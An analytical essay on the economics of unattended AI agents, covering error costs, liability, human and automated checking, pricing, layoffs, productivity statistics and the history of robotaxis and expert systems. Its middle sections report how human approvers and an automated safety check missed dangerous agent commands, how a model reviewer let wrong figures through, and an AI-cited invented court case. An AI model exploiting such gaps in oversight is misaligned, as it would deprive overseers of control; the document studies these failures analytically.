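The eight good scripts all used an existing software package for the difficult part of the analysis. The five with extreme errors tried to write a different method from scratch and made subtle mistakes, such as giving extra weight to the least certain observations. An employer could have improved the results a lot by telling the model which package to use, but would have needed a statistician to know which one.

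A plausible error can be more dangerous than an absurd one. A script that doesn't run does little harm, since somebody will notice. Anyone who looked at an error of 219 billion standard deviations would also notice the mistake, though in unattended work nobody looks. An error of three standard deviations is large enough to ruin a decision and might still get past a busy manager.

Perrett and colleagues tested one model, now old, on one problem. The model had a single attempt at each script and could not test or correct its code. Running the code, as current agents routinely do, would probably have let it fix the three crashes. A trial on invented data with a known answer would have exposed at least the largest errors. The researchers argue that if better prompting had helped, the credit would belong to the expert who wrote the prompt. That is fair when the prompt supplies the choice of method,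 but any competent programmer would think of running the code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what agents can do in late 2026. It is better evidence that buyers should ask for results from repeated runs, because a buyer who had seen only one of the good scripts would have badly misjudged the model.

### Who is responsible for a mistake?

A company that uses an agent will often have to pay for the agent's mistakes. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

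Liability raises *L*, which gives a company more reason to check for errors than it would have if its customers bore the losses. It doesn't by itself require a person to check each answer, since an airline is also responsible for what its employees tell customers. A vendor that sells finished work instead of software also faces a higher *L* if its contract makes it responsible for the result, because its shareholders take on losses that a seller of office tools would leave to the customer.

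Some laws require human oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reports that the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to monitor high-risk systems, interpret their output and override it. A company covered by such a law has to keep paying for supervision however accurate its model becomes, although it might not need to check every case.

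Zou and colleagues point out that a human supervisor can often serve as the legally responsible party. This protects customers only if the supervisor has the time and information to catch mistakes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the supervisor may see too little, get involved too late or have no authority to stop the work.

### Do people keep checking?

People often check an agent's work less as the agent does more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the company's programming agent and approved or refused its requests to run commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% for testers who had already answered 50 or more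 requests.

The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was about to let an automated check replace these approval requests by default. But its figures from ordinary use fit the same pattern. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command, most of which are presumably harmless, but reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. People seem to pay more attention when making a few important decisions than hundreds of trivial ones.

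Reviewers of finished code may also become less attentive. *Waypoint* (2026) cites research in which people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents came to approve more of it and comment on it less. The agents' code may have improved over the same period, which would justify the lighter review. But some errors get past review. Perrett and colleagues mention a 13-hour disruption at Amazon's cloud business that followed an error in AI-generated code, and a leading law firm that cited invented cases in court filings.

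Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents erodes the skills needed to supervise them. They build on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which an operator gets less practice as the machine does more, and so is less prepared to take over in an emergency. An adjuster who approves an agent's decisions all day may forget how to judge a difficult claim. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, breaks, and errors planted in the agent's output to test whether reviewers are paying attention. These measures make checking more expensive.

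The obvious objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Another Anthropic study, of how people use its programming agent, provides some evidence for this. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent proceed without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. This may be a better way to supervise than approving every step. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions, and that agents are improving faster than people can adjust.

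### Can software do the checking?

Anthropic's experiment also supports replacing human checkers. Its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its success rate didn't fall as sessions went on. It missed 116, and the human testers caught only six of those. Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point.

An automated check can therefore greatly change the cost comparison. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a cheap check catches 89% of its errors, leaving errors in 1.1% of tasks. If each remaining error costs $500 and redoing the task costs $100, adding a perfect human check would save an average of $4.40 per task, far less than the $30 it costs. If each error costs $50,000, the human check would save about $549 per task and be well worth keeping. Companies should thus be able to stop human checks first on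 work where mistakes are cheap. But the 89% figure applies to obviously dangerous commands, and software would probably find it harder to catch a subtle error in a claim.

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, argues that developers should stop approving an agent's steps and instead design a test that determines when the work is finished. Macedo ranks ways of checking the work on five levels. The strongest are exact tests, such as whether a program gives the expected answer, and fixed rules, such as whether a document has the required format. Delayed results from actual use rank third, followed by another model's judgement and then a person's approval. Of 50 automated routines for coding agents in a public collection, 35 relied mainly on exact tests or fixed rules, 11 on another model and only one on a person.

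The collection shows what developers choose to automate, but Macedo didn't measure how well the routines work. The routines' popularity is also weak evidence about jobs that lack exact tests. Macedo accepts this limit and warns developers not to treat a model's opinion as an exact test.

A model that checks another model can also be too trusting. Lijo had a Claude model review financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When he told the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it looked up far fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. It corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so the errors got through because it checked too few. Warning it not to trust the stated rate made no significant difference.

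Models may also share blind spots. If two checkers each miss 11% of errors independently, only about 1.2% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. A company can test for this by planting known errors in the work and seeing which ones get through. Despite its results, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

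## What do customers buy, and what happened when they cut staff?

Most customers in 2026 pay for models that help their staff or do tasks for staff to review, and programming is the most common use. Customers also delegate longer tasks than they did a year ago. Many employers have responded by hiring fewer people, but few can name a job that an agent took over completely.

### Programming comes first

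Anthropic (2026) analysed a million conversations from February 2026 and matched them to the occupations that normally do such work. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. Their share was falling there as programmers moved to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but rising in the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software.

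In June, Anthropic (2026) counted what each conversation produced and found that about a sixth produced code or other technical work. The count covers only the chat service and Cowork, an agent for office work, and leaves out Claude Code, so the figure doesn't mean that programming had halved.

Both reports count conversations rather than revenue. Programming probably accounts for a larger share of revenue than of conversations, because bigger jobs use more computing. In the June data, a typical app-building conversation used more than three times the median number of tokens (the units of text that API customers pay for), while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Programmers can also test code easily, which helps explain why they were early customers, and insurers may not adopt the models as quickly.

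### How much do customers delegate?

Anthropic calls a conversation *automated* if the user hands over a task with little or no further input, and *augmented* if the user and Claude work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automated, compared with about half of conversations on Claude.ai. The augmented share on Claude.ai rose slightly, from 52% in November 2025 to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land. The automated share of API use fell sharply over the same three months, though PPC Land attributes this to a change in how workflows are classified.

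Anthropic counts a conversation as automated even if a person checks the result afterward, as when a lawyer asks Claude to translate a contract and then reads every line of the translation. The 77% is therefore an upper limit on how much of that work went unchecked, and the true share could be far lower.

The product also affects how much people delegate. The median conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but only a single instruction in Claude Code. Anthropic rates Claude's autonomy on a five-point scale, and the average is 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, mostly because people delegate more when doing the same kinds of task. A gap remains when both products run the same model. Some of the growth in delegation may therefore come from better software around the models, and an investor could mistake that growth for increasing trust in the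 models.

People stay involved in the most valuable work. Claude writes about a third more per turn in conversations that match higher-paid occupations than in those that match lower-paid ones, but users also take about 1.5 times as many turns.

OpenAI's data show a faster shift to delegation. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports over five million weekly users in June, about 20% of them office workers outside software development.

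The eight-hour figure measures the work people asked agents to do, and the agents may have failed at much of it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, also cautions that all the numbers come from OpenAI. Two of the academics on the study worked as paid contractors. Adoption was lower and more uneven outside OpenAI than inside it, so the company's own use of agents is a poor guide to how much its customers use them.

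Businesses want the best models. Between April 20 and November 22, 2026, weekly requests to OpenAI's most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while requests to all its models rose 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Departments where a new model improved more on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, tended to increase their use faster. But the correlation across 19 departments was only 0.34, which means score gains account for about 12% of the variation in growth. A seller can't assume that a much higher score will bring in proportionally more business.

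### Paying by seat, by use or by result

A *seat* is a monthly subscription for one employee, so a vendor that sells seats loses revenue when a customer replaces staff with agents. Seats are the natural way to charge for AI that assists employees.

A customer who pays by use is charged for computing, whether or not the agent succeeds. This suits delegated work, because an agent can run while its user sleeps, but it makes the bill hard to predict. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Found AI Makes Impractical Work Worth Doing* reports that Uber's spending on AI far exceeded its projections as its engineers used Claude Code more. The overrun suggests that the engineers found the agent useful, but it doesn't show that the results were worth what Uber paid.

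Under the third arrangement, the customer pays only for a completed result. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, began charging 99 cents in 2023 for each enquiry its agent resolved. If an attempt costs the vendor *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, each paid result costs the vendor c/p on average. At 30 cents per attempt and a 60% success rate, which are made-up but plausible numbers, each result costs the vendor 50 cents and leaves it 49 cents of the 99-cent price. At a 30% success rate, each result would cost the vendor a dollar, and it would lose a cent.

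| The customer pays for | Who bears the cost of a failed attempt | What the customer has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A seat | The customer, in wasted staff time | That employees will use the tool enough |
| Computing used | The customer, in fees and staff time | That the agent succeeds often enough to justify the bill |
| A completed result | The vendor, if somebody notices the failure | The vendor's definition of a result |

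Paying by result seems to be the strongest sign of confidence in unattended work, but its strength depends largely on how a result is defined. Intercom counts an enquiry as resolved if the customer confirms it or leaves without asking for more help, so someone who gives up in frustration can count as a success. Paying by result also works best for short, similar tasks. It would be hard to write such a contract for an investigation into a suspicious fire.

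Salesforce, the business software company, has charged on all three bases, or something close to them. It launched its customer-service agents in October 2024 at $2 per conversation, and in 2025 it added a charge of ten cents per action and flat monthly fees per employee. Salesforce would have had little reason to bring back per-employee pricing if customers had been confident that agents would soon do most of the work, though customers may simply have wanted a predictable bill.

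### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a company replacing people with a language model and then reconsidering. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

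Klarna kept the assistant, which critics often leave out. In November 2025 it reported that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. Its workforce had fallen from about 5,500 in 2022 to about 2,900, mainly because it didn't replace people who left. These are the company's own estimates, and outside contractors, who don't appear in its headcount, had done much of its customer service. Klarna seems to have automated the easy enquiries profitably and then found it had cut too far on the rest.

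The Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a clearer mistake. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and managers were having to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that it had not properly assessed whether it needed the jobs.

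### Two companies in 2026

In February 2026 Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, announced that it would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 to just under 6,000. Dorsey said that AI tools let much smaller teams do the work, and the share price jumped. But Block had more than tripled its staff between 2019 and 2023, so it might have been overstaffed even without AI. The jump in the share price is evidence that investors liked the lower wage bill, not that agents could do 4,000 people's jobs.

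Anthropic itself is the best-documented success. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August its interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Staff wrote more code, closed more sales and processed more contracts per person. The researchers also found that the same employees produced more as they took up new AI tools, so the gain doesn't come only from hiring better people.

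Supervision now limits how much more Anthropic can get from its agents. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) adds that 80% of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). If that share applies to the August ratio, each hour of an agent's work gets a little over two minutes of human attention, which is too little for anyone to check all of it closely.

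Anthropic changed its workforce without mass layoffs. Since March 2025, entry-level technical roles have fallen from nearly 30% of its hires to 9%. Outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned Anthropic's motives for publishing the report, since it appeared shortly before the company's share sale. Anthropic's employees know the models unusually well and work mostly with text and code, so its results are better treated as an upper estimate of what an ordinary company could achieve this year.

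### Which job cuts did AI cause?

An employer may cut jobs because an agent has taken over the work and it needs fewer people. It may also cut jobs to pay for AI, because it expects agents to do the work later, or because sales have fallen and AI makes a better explanation. All four can appear in the news as "AI layoffs", but only the first is evidence that a model can replace workers.

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, thinks that large technology companies are mostly using AI as an excuse for having hired too many people during and after the pandemic. 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, quotes him as saying that an executive at one such company privately called its cuts "right-sizing". One conversation is weak evidence, though it fits Block's history. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks US job cut announcements, found that employers blamed AI for about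 55,000 of the 1.2 million cuts announced in 2025, or less than 5%. The count relies on employers' stated reasons, so it includes cuts that AI didn't cause and misses cuts that employers would rather not blame on AI.

Layoff counts also leave out people a company never hires. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because the position had been eliminated. Most of the reductions in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff, and about a third came from not replacing people who resigned. ServiceNow's finance chief similarly told investors in October that the software company was "able to not hire as many people".

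Neely also describes a company in the study that had an agent check documents against its approval rules, then dropped more than 90% of its planned reviewer hires. This is close to what investors in labour-replacing AI hope for, and the task had written rules. Nine companies reduced outsourcing in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). This supports Sequoia's advice to founders to start with work that companies already outsource.

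Among uses with a clear benefit, 55% increased what the company produced and 19% cut its costs. A vendor that wants part of the wage budget would prefer the cost-cutting share to be higher, because a saved salary is easier to price than extra output that may not sell. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that Anthropic chose the companies to be varied rather than representative. The companies are also Anthropic's customers, and presumably more satisfied than those that tried Claude and stopped.

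### Where the 95% came from

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), stated that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. This is the most quoted statistic against business AI, and news of the report contributed to a fall in technology shares in August 2025.

The researchers reviewed about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences. They then estimated how many organisations reached each stage with two kinds of tool:

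| Share of organisations that | General-purpose chatbots | Tools built for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Looked into them | 80% | 60% |
| Ran a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Put them into successful use | 40% | 5% |

The version most people repeat, "95% of pilots fail", is wrong even by the report's own numbers. The 95% is everything except the 5% in the bottom right, so it counts organisations that never ran a pilot as failures. Of the organisations that piloted a task-specific tool, a quarter succeeded (5 out of 20). For chatbots, the figure was four-fifths.

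Critics raised other problems. The researchers counted a task-specific tool as a success only if its users or executives judged that it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and they had no company accounts to check this against. If the 5% refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it means two or three of them, and a sample that small is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 16%. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents, and the report recommended agents that learn and remember as the remedy.

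The report does support the narrower finding that, in the first half of 2025, few organisations had got a custom-built AI tool into regular, profitable use, while many were getting some value from ordinary chatbots. Staff at most of the companies were using personal chatbot accounts for work, and any benefit from these would not have shown up in the results of official projects.

### Gartner's forecast so far

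In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or weak risk controls. It also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell "agentic" products really did. The forecast was the judgement of Gartner's analysts. An accompanying poll of 3,412 webinar attendees asked how much their organisations had invested, which is weak evidence of how many projects they would cancel.

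Gartner's forecast has been neither confirmed nor refuted, because its deadline is more than a year away and nobody appears to have published a count of cancelled projects. The causes Gartner named seem to be real. Uber, for example, had trouble with costs, and PYMNTS found that 71% of executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue considered their own organisation's readiness the main limit on what AI could do for them, while 11% blamed the technology.

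Growth in agent use suggests that customers aren't giving up on agents, but it doesn't contradict Gartner's forecast of project cancellations. Suppose a company runs ten projects at $1 million each, cancels four and doubles its spending on the other six. Its cancellation rate matches Gartner's forecast, yet its AI suppliers now receive $12 million instead of $10 million. Investors should therefore care more about growth in the surviving projects than about the number of cancellations.

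### Were developers really slower with AI?

In early 2025 the evaluator METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred the use of AI for each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported that tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers expected beforehand that AI would make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

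This result applies only to models from early 2025 and developers with an average of five years' experience on the project they were working on, and it is now out of date. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026 it reported that developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

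METR considered these figures unreliable and thought the real gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI half the time. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined admitted holding back some tasks for the same reason, presumably the ones where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. It decided to redesign the experiment. Sceptics who still quote the 19% as a finding about current agents are wrong, but METR hasn't measured a large gain in a trial free of these problems either.

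In Anthropic's June 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 86% reported that AI had made them faster. They may well be right about the newer models, but sincere self-reports can still be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial were just as sincere, and their beliefs about their speed did not match the times METR recorded.

### What national data show

Survey estimates of how many companies use AI vary widely. The US Census Bureau found that about 17% of firms did in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88% in November 2025. The Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 firms, nearly all of them small, while McKinsey's respondents are mostly from larger ones, so both figures can be roughly right. A technology that most small firms don't use will take time to affect national statistics.

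Economists usually look first at labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Syverson (2026) writes in *Understanding AI and Productivity* that it grew by about 1.5% a year in the United States during the 2010s, roughly half the rate of the boom from 1995 to 2004. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, calculates that it has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019.

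The pickup began too early for language models to explain much of it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff with most of its analysis from June, concludes that the pickup probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The paper finds that AI has had only small effects on productivity so far and small, mixed effects on employment, and that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

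Labour productivity can also rise because workers have more equipment. To separate this out, economists estimate *total factor productivity*, the part of growth that extra hours and equipment don't explain. In simplified form:

growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + α × growth in equipment per hour

The weight α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, often around 0.35. If output per hour grows by 2.5% and equipment per hour by 4%, the equipment accounts for 1.4 percentage points of the output growth and total factor productivity for the other 1.1. A boom in data-centre construction can therefore raise labour productivity before any customer becomes more efficient. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that recent labour productivity growth of about 2.5% no longer looks like a technology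 boom after such adjustments. Mihov calculates that total factor productivity fell in 2026.

Furman is slightly more hopeful. In July he guessed that AI might have added about half a percentage point to US productivity in total since 2019, which is worth roughly $160 billion a year on output of $32.5 trillion. In November he wrote in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) that signs of a productivity gain from AI were visible "if you squint" but "debatable and not large". He estimates that the data-centre boom has raised US output by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment is imported, and that the boom and the rise in share prices have together raised it by about 0.6%. Those gains come from spending on AI and spending prompted by higher AI share prices, so they don't measure whether AI makes anyone more productive.

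The United States is now spending about $840 billion a year on data centres and the equipment inside them. Assuming the assets last five years, and allowing for a 10% return and a 60% margin, one year of this spending requires about $420 billion of annual revenue. Furman's $160 billion would not be enough even if sellers could collect all of it. Sellers also have customers abroad, and his estimate was rough and is several months old. But customers will have to gain much more from AI than has shown up in the national data so far.

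### Why the gains may come late

The usual explanation for the delay is the *productivity J-curve*. A company that adopts a new technology first spends staff time learning it, rewriting procedures and fixing what breaks. Those hours count as a cost immediately, but the better procedures they produce don't count as output, so measured productivity falls before it rises. Furman thinks companies are at different points on this curve. Some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI, most have barely begun, and perhaps 10% have already made large gains. If companies were all of similar size, and that 10% became 10% more productive while another 20% became 3% less productive and the rest didn't change, the average gain would be only 0.4%.

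Electricity is the standard precedent. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate's banking committee that factories had been laid out around a central engine that drove every machine by belts. Electric motors allowed a better layout, but manufacturers had to rebuild their factories to benefit. Companies in Anthropic's interviews likewise often found AI most valuable when they reorganised jobs around it. Some economists think the wait for productivity gains is nearly over. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports that Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson believed the United States had entered the "harvest phase" of the curve after productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025. The Federal Reserve paper and Mihov's calculations, which both came later, give little support to that date.

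The J-curve is a reasonable argument, but its supporters can use it to excuse almost any disappointing result. One test is whether companies that reorganised first pull ahead of similar companies that didn't, and Anthropic's output per employee is an early, self-reported sign that they might. Investors in data centres also have less time than the owners of electrified factories did. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, but a chip bought in 2026 may have only five or six years to earn back its price.

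## What happened to earlier promises of autonomy?

In the 2010s carmakers promised driverless taxis, much as AI companies now promise agents that do whole jobs. Driverless taxis became a substantial service in the mid-2020s, but by then most of the carmakers that had promised them for around 2020 had given up and written off billions of dollars.

### Ford, General Motors and Tesla

In August 2016 Ford said it intended to have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years, at first for ride-hailing, as Durbin reported in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021* (2016). In 2017 Ford committed $1 billion to Argo AI, a start-up that would develop the software, and Volkswagen later took an equal stake. The two carmakers closed Argo in October 2022. Ford wrote down its investment by $2.7 billion, which turned a profitable quarter into a net loss of $827 million.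 According to Just Auto, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, conceded that profitable self-driving at scale was "a long way off" and added that Ford might not need to create the technology itself.

Ford's management told analysts that, by one estimate, companies had already put more than $100 billion into "Level 4" autonomy without anyone finding a profitable business model at scale, according to Equibles' transcript of the call. A Level 4 car drives itself with nobody ready to take over, but only in certain places or conditions. The equivalent in office work is software that works unattended within limits its maker chooses.

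In November 2017, General Motors (GM) told investors that it would launch fleets of driverless taxis in several crowded cities in 2019, as Sage and Lienert reported in *GM plans large-scale launch of self-driving cars* (2017). AP quoted the company as expecting "commercial launch at scale", with no backup driver. GM's president, Dan Ammann, said that each car could eventually bring in several hundred thousand dollars over its life, while GM collected about $30,000 on average for an ordinary vehicle. Fortune (2017) reported GM's claim that its rides would cost far less than Uber's. GM would sell the finished ride instead of the car, and so collect the part of the fare that pays a driver. Sequoia now describes the same attraction to founders.

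Cruise, GM's robotaxi subsidiary, didn't charge for a driverless ride until June 2022. In October 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and Cruise stopped its service. Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* reports that GM's chief executive had planned on $50 billion of revenue from Cruise by 2030. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis, citing increasing competition and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand. By then Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 on revenue of less than $500 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Mathews pointed out in *With General Motors pulling the plug on Cruise* (2024) that this left Tesla as the only American carmaker still pursuing robotaxis.

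Ford and GM both moved engineers to driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while the driver watches the road. When GM gave up on robotaxis, which were still far from profitable, it was already selling its driver-assistance system on more than 20 models, and customers were driving over 10 million miles a month with it.

Tesla has repeatedly promised self-driving cars. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) quotes its chief executive, Elon Musk, calling self-driving "almost...a solved problem" in 2015. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In July 2025 he said Tesla's robotaxis would be available to half the US population by the end of that year. A year later they were running in a handful of cities in Texas and Florida, often only in outlying areas, according to Reuters' *Tesla’s once-bullish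 tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).

The service has grown quickly since then. In their best week up to late October 2026, Tesla's cars drove 558,000 miles without a safety monitor, according to Lambert (2026), *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports that Tesla's two-seat Cybercab now carries passengers in Austin and Dallas. It has no steering wheel or pedals, like the car Ford promised for 2021.

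### Waymo's later success

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is well ahead of Tesla. In the spring of 2026, its cars averaged 3.9 million miles a week with only riders aboard, about seven times Tesla's best week. Waymo raised $16 billion in February at a valuation of $126 billion and was operating in 15 US cities by October, the Fortune reporter Hong (2026) writes in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*.

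Sceptics misjudged the technology too. A magazine ran a headline in 2022 saying that self-driving cars were "going nowhere", and Thais still thought in 2024 that safe and reliable ones would not arrive soon. But Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025.

Waymo's cars still need people occasionally. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyses Waymo's mandatory reports to California's regulator. In the third quarter of 2026, remote staff helped cars 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides. Waymo also kept its cars off freeways for more than two months in the middle of the year. A few remote helpers presumably cost much less than a driver in every car, so a robotaxi business can probably succeed without full autonomy in the strictest sense.

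Waymo may take a long time to become profitable, though. Alphabet reports Waymo's results as part of a division called Other Bets, which took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. Some of that loss comes from other businesses. Hubbard also found that 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1% in the quarter before. Waymo no longer has to pay drivers, but it still has to pay for cars, depots, remote staff and empty trips.

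### Who made money from self-driving?

An investor in Cruise could profit only by selling in time. SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $900 million in 2018 and sold its stake to GM for $2.1 billion in March 2022, three months before Cruise first charged for a driverless ride. GM kept its stake and lost money on Cruise.

Few people could have invested directly in Waymo in 2017, because it took no outside money until 2020. They could have bought Alphabet shares and done very well, but hardly because of Waymo. Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo, still accounts for only 0.29% of the company's revenue.

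Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) presents a database of 914 AI companies that the Chinese outlet Beating compiled. It includes 35 self-driving companies that raised money between 2016 and 2021, of which Cruise raised the most. Adjusted for inflation, investment in self-driving companies fell from $11.1 billion in 2021 to $1.7 billion in 2023, then reached $18.7 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Many of the early companies were gone before investment recovered, and Waymo has received 68% of the money raised since 2024.

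Other firms absorbed 64% of the self-driving companies in the database that no longer operate independently, and most of the rest closed or went bankrupt. Beating recorded how companies ended, not what their investors earned, so it can't show exactly how many investors lost money. Investors can also lose money when a company is sold. Amazon reportedly bought the robotaxi developer Zoox in 2020 for less than half of its 2018 valuation.

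A simple example suggests that even a diversified investor would have struggled. Suppose someone had put equal sums into ten early companies, lost everything on eight and got their money back on the ninth. To break even, they would need the tenth to return nine times what they had put into it. Waymo's first outside investors bought in at a reported valuation of about $30 billion, and their gain on paper by February 2026 was less than fourfold.

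Tesla's shareholders did much better, although Musk missed most of his target dates. The company's value rose from roughly $30 billion in late 2016 to $1.48 trillion just before its July 2026 results, partly because it sold millions of electric cars, which people drove themselves. But Reuters attributes Tesla's valuation, at more than 166 times expected earnings, to hopes for robotaxis and humanoid robots. The shares fell almost 10% the day after executives spoke more cautiously about the rollout.

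Language models have an advantage over robotaxis. A taxi with an employee behind the wheel to supervise it saves no wages, so the business makes little sense until the employee can leave. But an insurer can save money with a model even if it still has to check the model's work. Cruise's total revenue never reached $500 million, while Anthropic takes in more than that every three days, mostly from customers who presumably still check the output. The comparison with Cruise is most worrying for investors who paid a price that makes sense only if customers stop checking.

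### Expert systems and Lisp machines

The AI boom of the 1980s ended worse than the first wave of self-driving. Its main product was the expert system, a program that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. Programmers wrote the rules after interviewing specialists. Some expert systems worked well. The computer maker Digital Equipment used one called XCON to check that customers' orders included the right parts, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. But the rules were expensive to keep up to date, and the programs failed on cases nobody had foreseen.

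Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, costly computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that AI researchers preferred. Cheaper general-purpose workstations soon took over the market. Governments cut funding around the same time, and one expert-system company after another failed. By Beating's figures, attendance at the main US AI conference fell from 5,334 in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993. Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993. Its assets sold for about $535,000 two years later, and shareholders got nothing.

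Beating considers this the only time that money and people left AI as a whole. Historians usually count an earlier "AI winter" in the 1970s, but it mostly cut research budgets, since there was hardly any AI industry yet. After more recent disappointments, such as the fall in funding for computer vision after 2020, investors mostly moved their money to another kind of AI.

A collapse like the one in the 1980s seems less likely now because the money comes from different sources. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a history column in *Communications of the ACM*, describes twentieth-century AI as government-funded and today's as investor-funded. A few public agencies could then badly damage the field by withdrawing their support. Developers now have many paying customers, but a handful of cloud companies pay for most of the data centres, and they too could all cut back at once.

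### How often do AI promises come true?

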